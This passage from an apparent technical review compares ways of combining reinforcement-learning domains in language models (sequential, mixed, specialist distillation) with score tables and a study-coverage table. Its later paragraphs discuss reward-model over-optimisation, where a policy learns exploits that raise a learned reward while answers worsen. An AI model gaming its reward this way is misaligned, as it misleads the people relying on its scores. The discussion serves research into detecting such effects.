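| Sequential training | 55.2 | 86.5 | 47.8 | 78% |
| Mixed training | 58.2 | 84.8 | 48.8 | 88% |
| Fine-tuning on specialists' answers | 57.5 | 87.2 | 45.8 | 82% |
| Adding up specialists' weight changes | 56.7 | 87.0 | 48.8 | 86% |
| Distillation | 58.4 | 85.9 | 50.4 | 94% |

Sequential training came last, but it was run in only one order, with instruction following first, then mathematics, then software engineering. Its mathematics score fell during the software stage. The whole gap between sequential and mixed training comes from mathematics, because the differences in the other two domains cancel out. In mathematics, 3 points amount to fewer than two problems out of 60. Adding the specialists' weight changes to the fine-tuned model, without further training, also beat sequential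 training. That method is fragile, though, since a plain average of the specialists' weights kept only 33 percent of the gain.

Distillation's lead over mixed training is also small. More than half of it comes from fixing 8 more bugs out of 500 on SWE-bench Verified. Ma and colleagues report that the student needed about 25,000 to 30,000 samples in instruction following and software engineering to level off near the specialists' performance, while mixed training needed 150,000 to 180,000 in each domain. These figures exclude the samples used to train the specialists, so they cover only the step that combines skills.

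The practical advantages of training specialists separately may matter more than the scores. Teams can train them in parallel, and a failed run in one domain doesn't disturb the others. Specialists can also use settings that would conflict in a single run. For example, DeepSeek trained specialists for three levels of reasoning effort, each with its own length penalty and context limit.

Other developers have adapted the approach. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a stage of reinforcement learning on several domains at once, followed by training twelve specialists and a final distillation. *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes distilling specialists into a student made by merging several fine-tuned models. Both use specialist training in addition to another way of combining domains.

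### What the studies measure

The table shows which effects each comparison can detect. The last three rows are experiments from Olmo 3, ByteDance and Nemotron-Cascade.

| Study | Rewards | Forgetting | Interference | Learning speed | Over-optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Verifiers | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* | Verifier and reward model | Yes | Yes | Partly | No, final chat scores only |
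| Ding and colleagues | Known answers, tests and a judge | Yes | Yes | No | No, same judge in training and testing |
| Lin and colleagues | Verifier | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Song and colleagues | Verifiers | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Ma and colleagues | Mostly verifiers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Olmo 3 | Verifiers and a judge | No | Yes | Partly | Indirectly |
| ByteDance | Verifiers and learned rewards | No | No | Yes | Indirectly |
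| Nemotron-Cascade | Verifiers and learned rewards | Yes | No | No | Indirectly |

Ding and colleagues' creative-writing score rose from 81.8 to 86.5 during the writing stage, but the language model that scored the test had also provided the training reward. The improvement carried over to new prompts, so the policy had not merely overfitted to the training prompts. It is still unknown whether people would prefer the new stories.

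Results from verifiers apply only partly to learned rewards. Forgetting and interference arise because the domains share weights, so they should occur with any reward. But training too long mostly wastes compute when the verifier is sound, while with a reward model it can make the answers worse. In Gao and colleagues' law, that damage depends on how far the policy moves under a given reward model. Two schedules that give chat the same number of steps may therefore over-optimise about equally, even if one of them forgets far more. Forgetting could even help, since a mathematics stage that undoes some of the chat training may also undo the exploits learned during it.

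The Baidu experiments would be the easiest to extend, because they already pair a reward model with a verifier in both orders. The extension would score each checkpoint's chat answers with both the reward model and an independent judge. If both scores fell during Llama's mathematics stage, forgetting caused the collapse in chat. If the judge's score was already falling during the chat stage while the reward model's score rose, the policy had over-optimised before the mathematics stage began.
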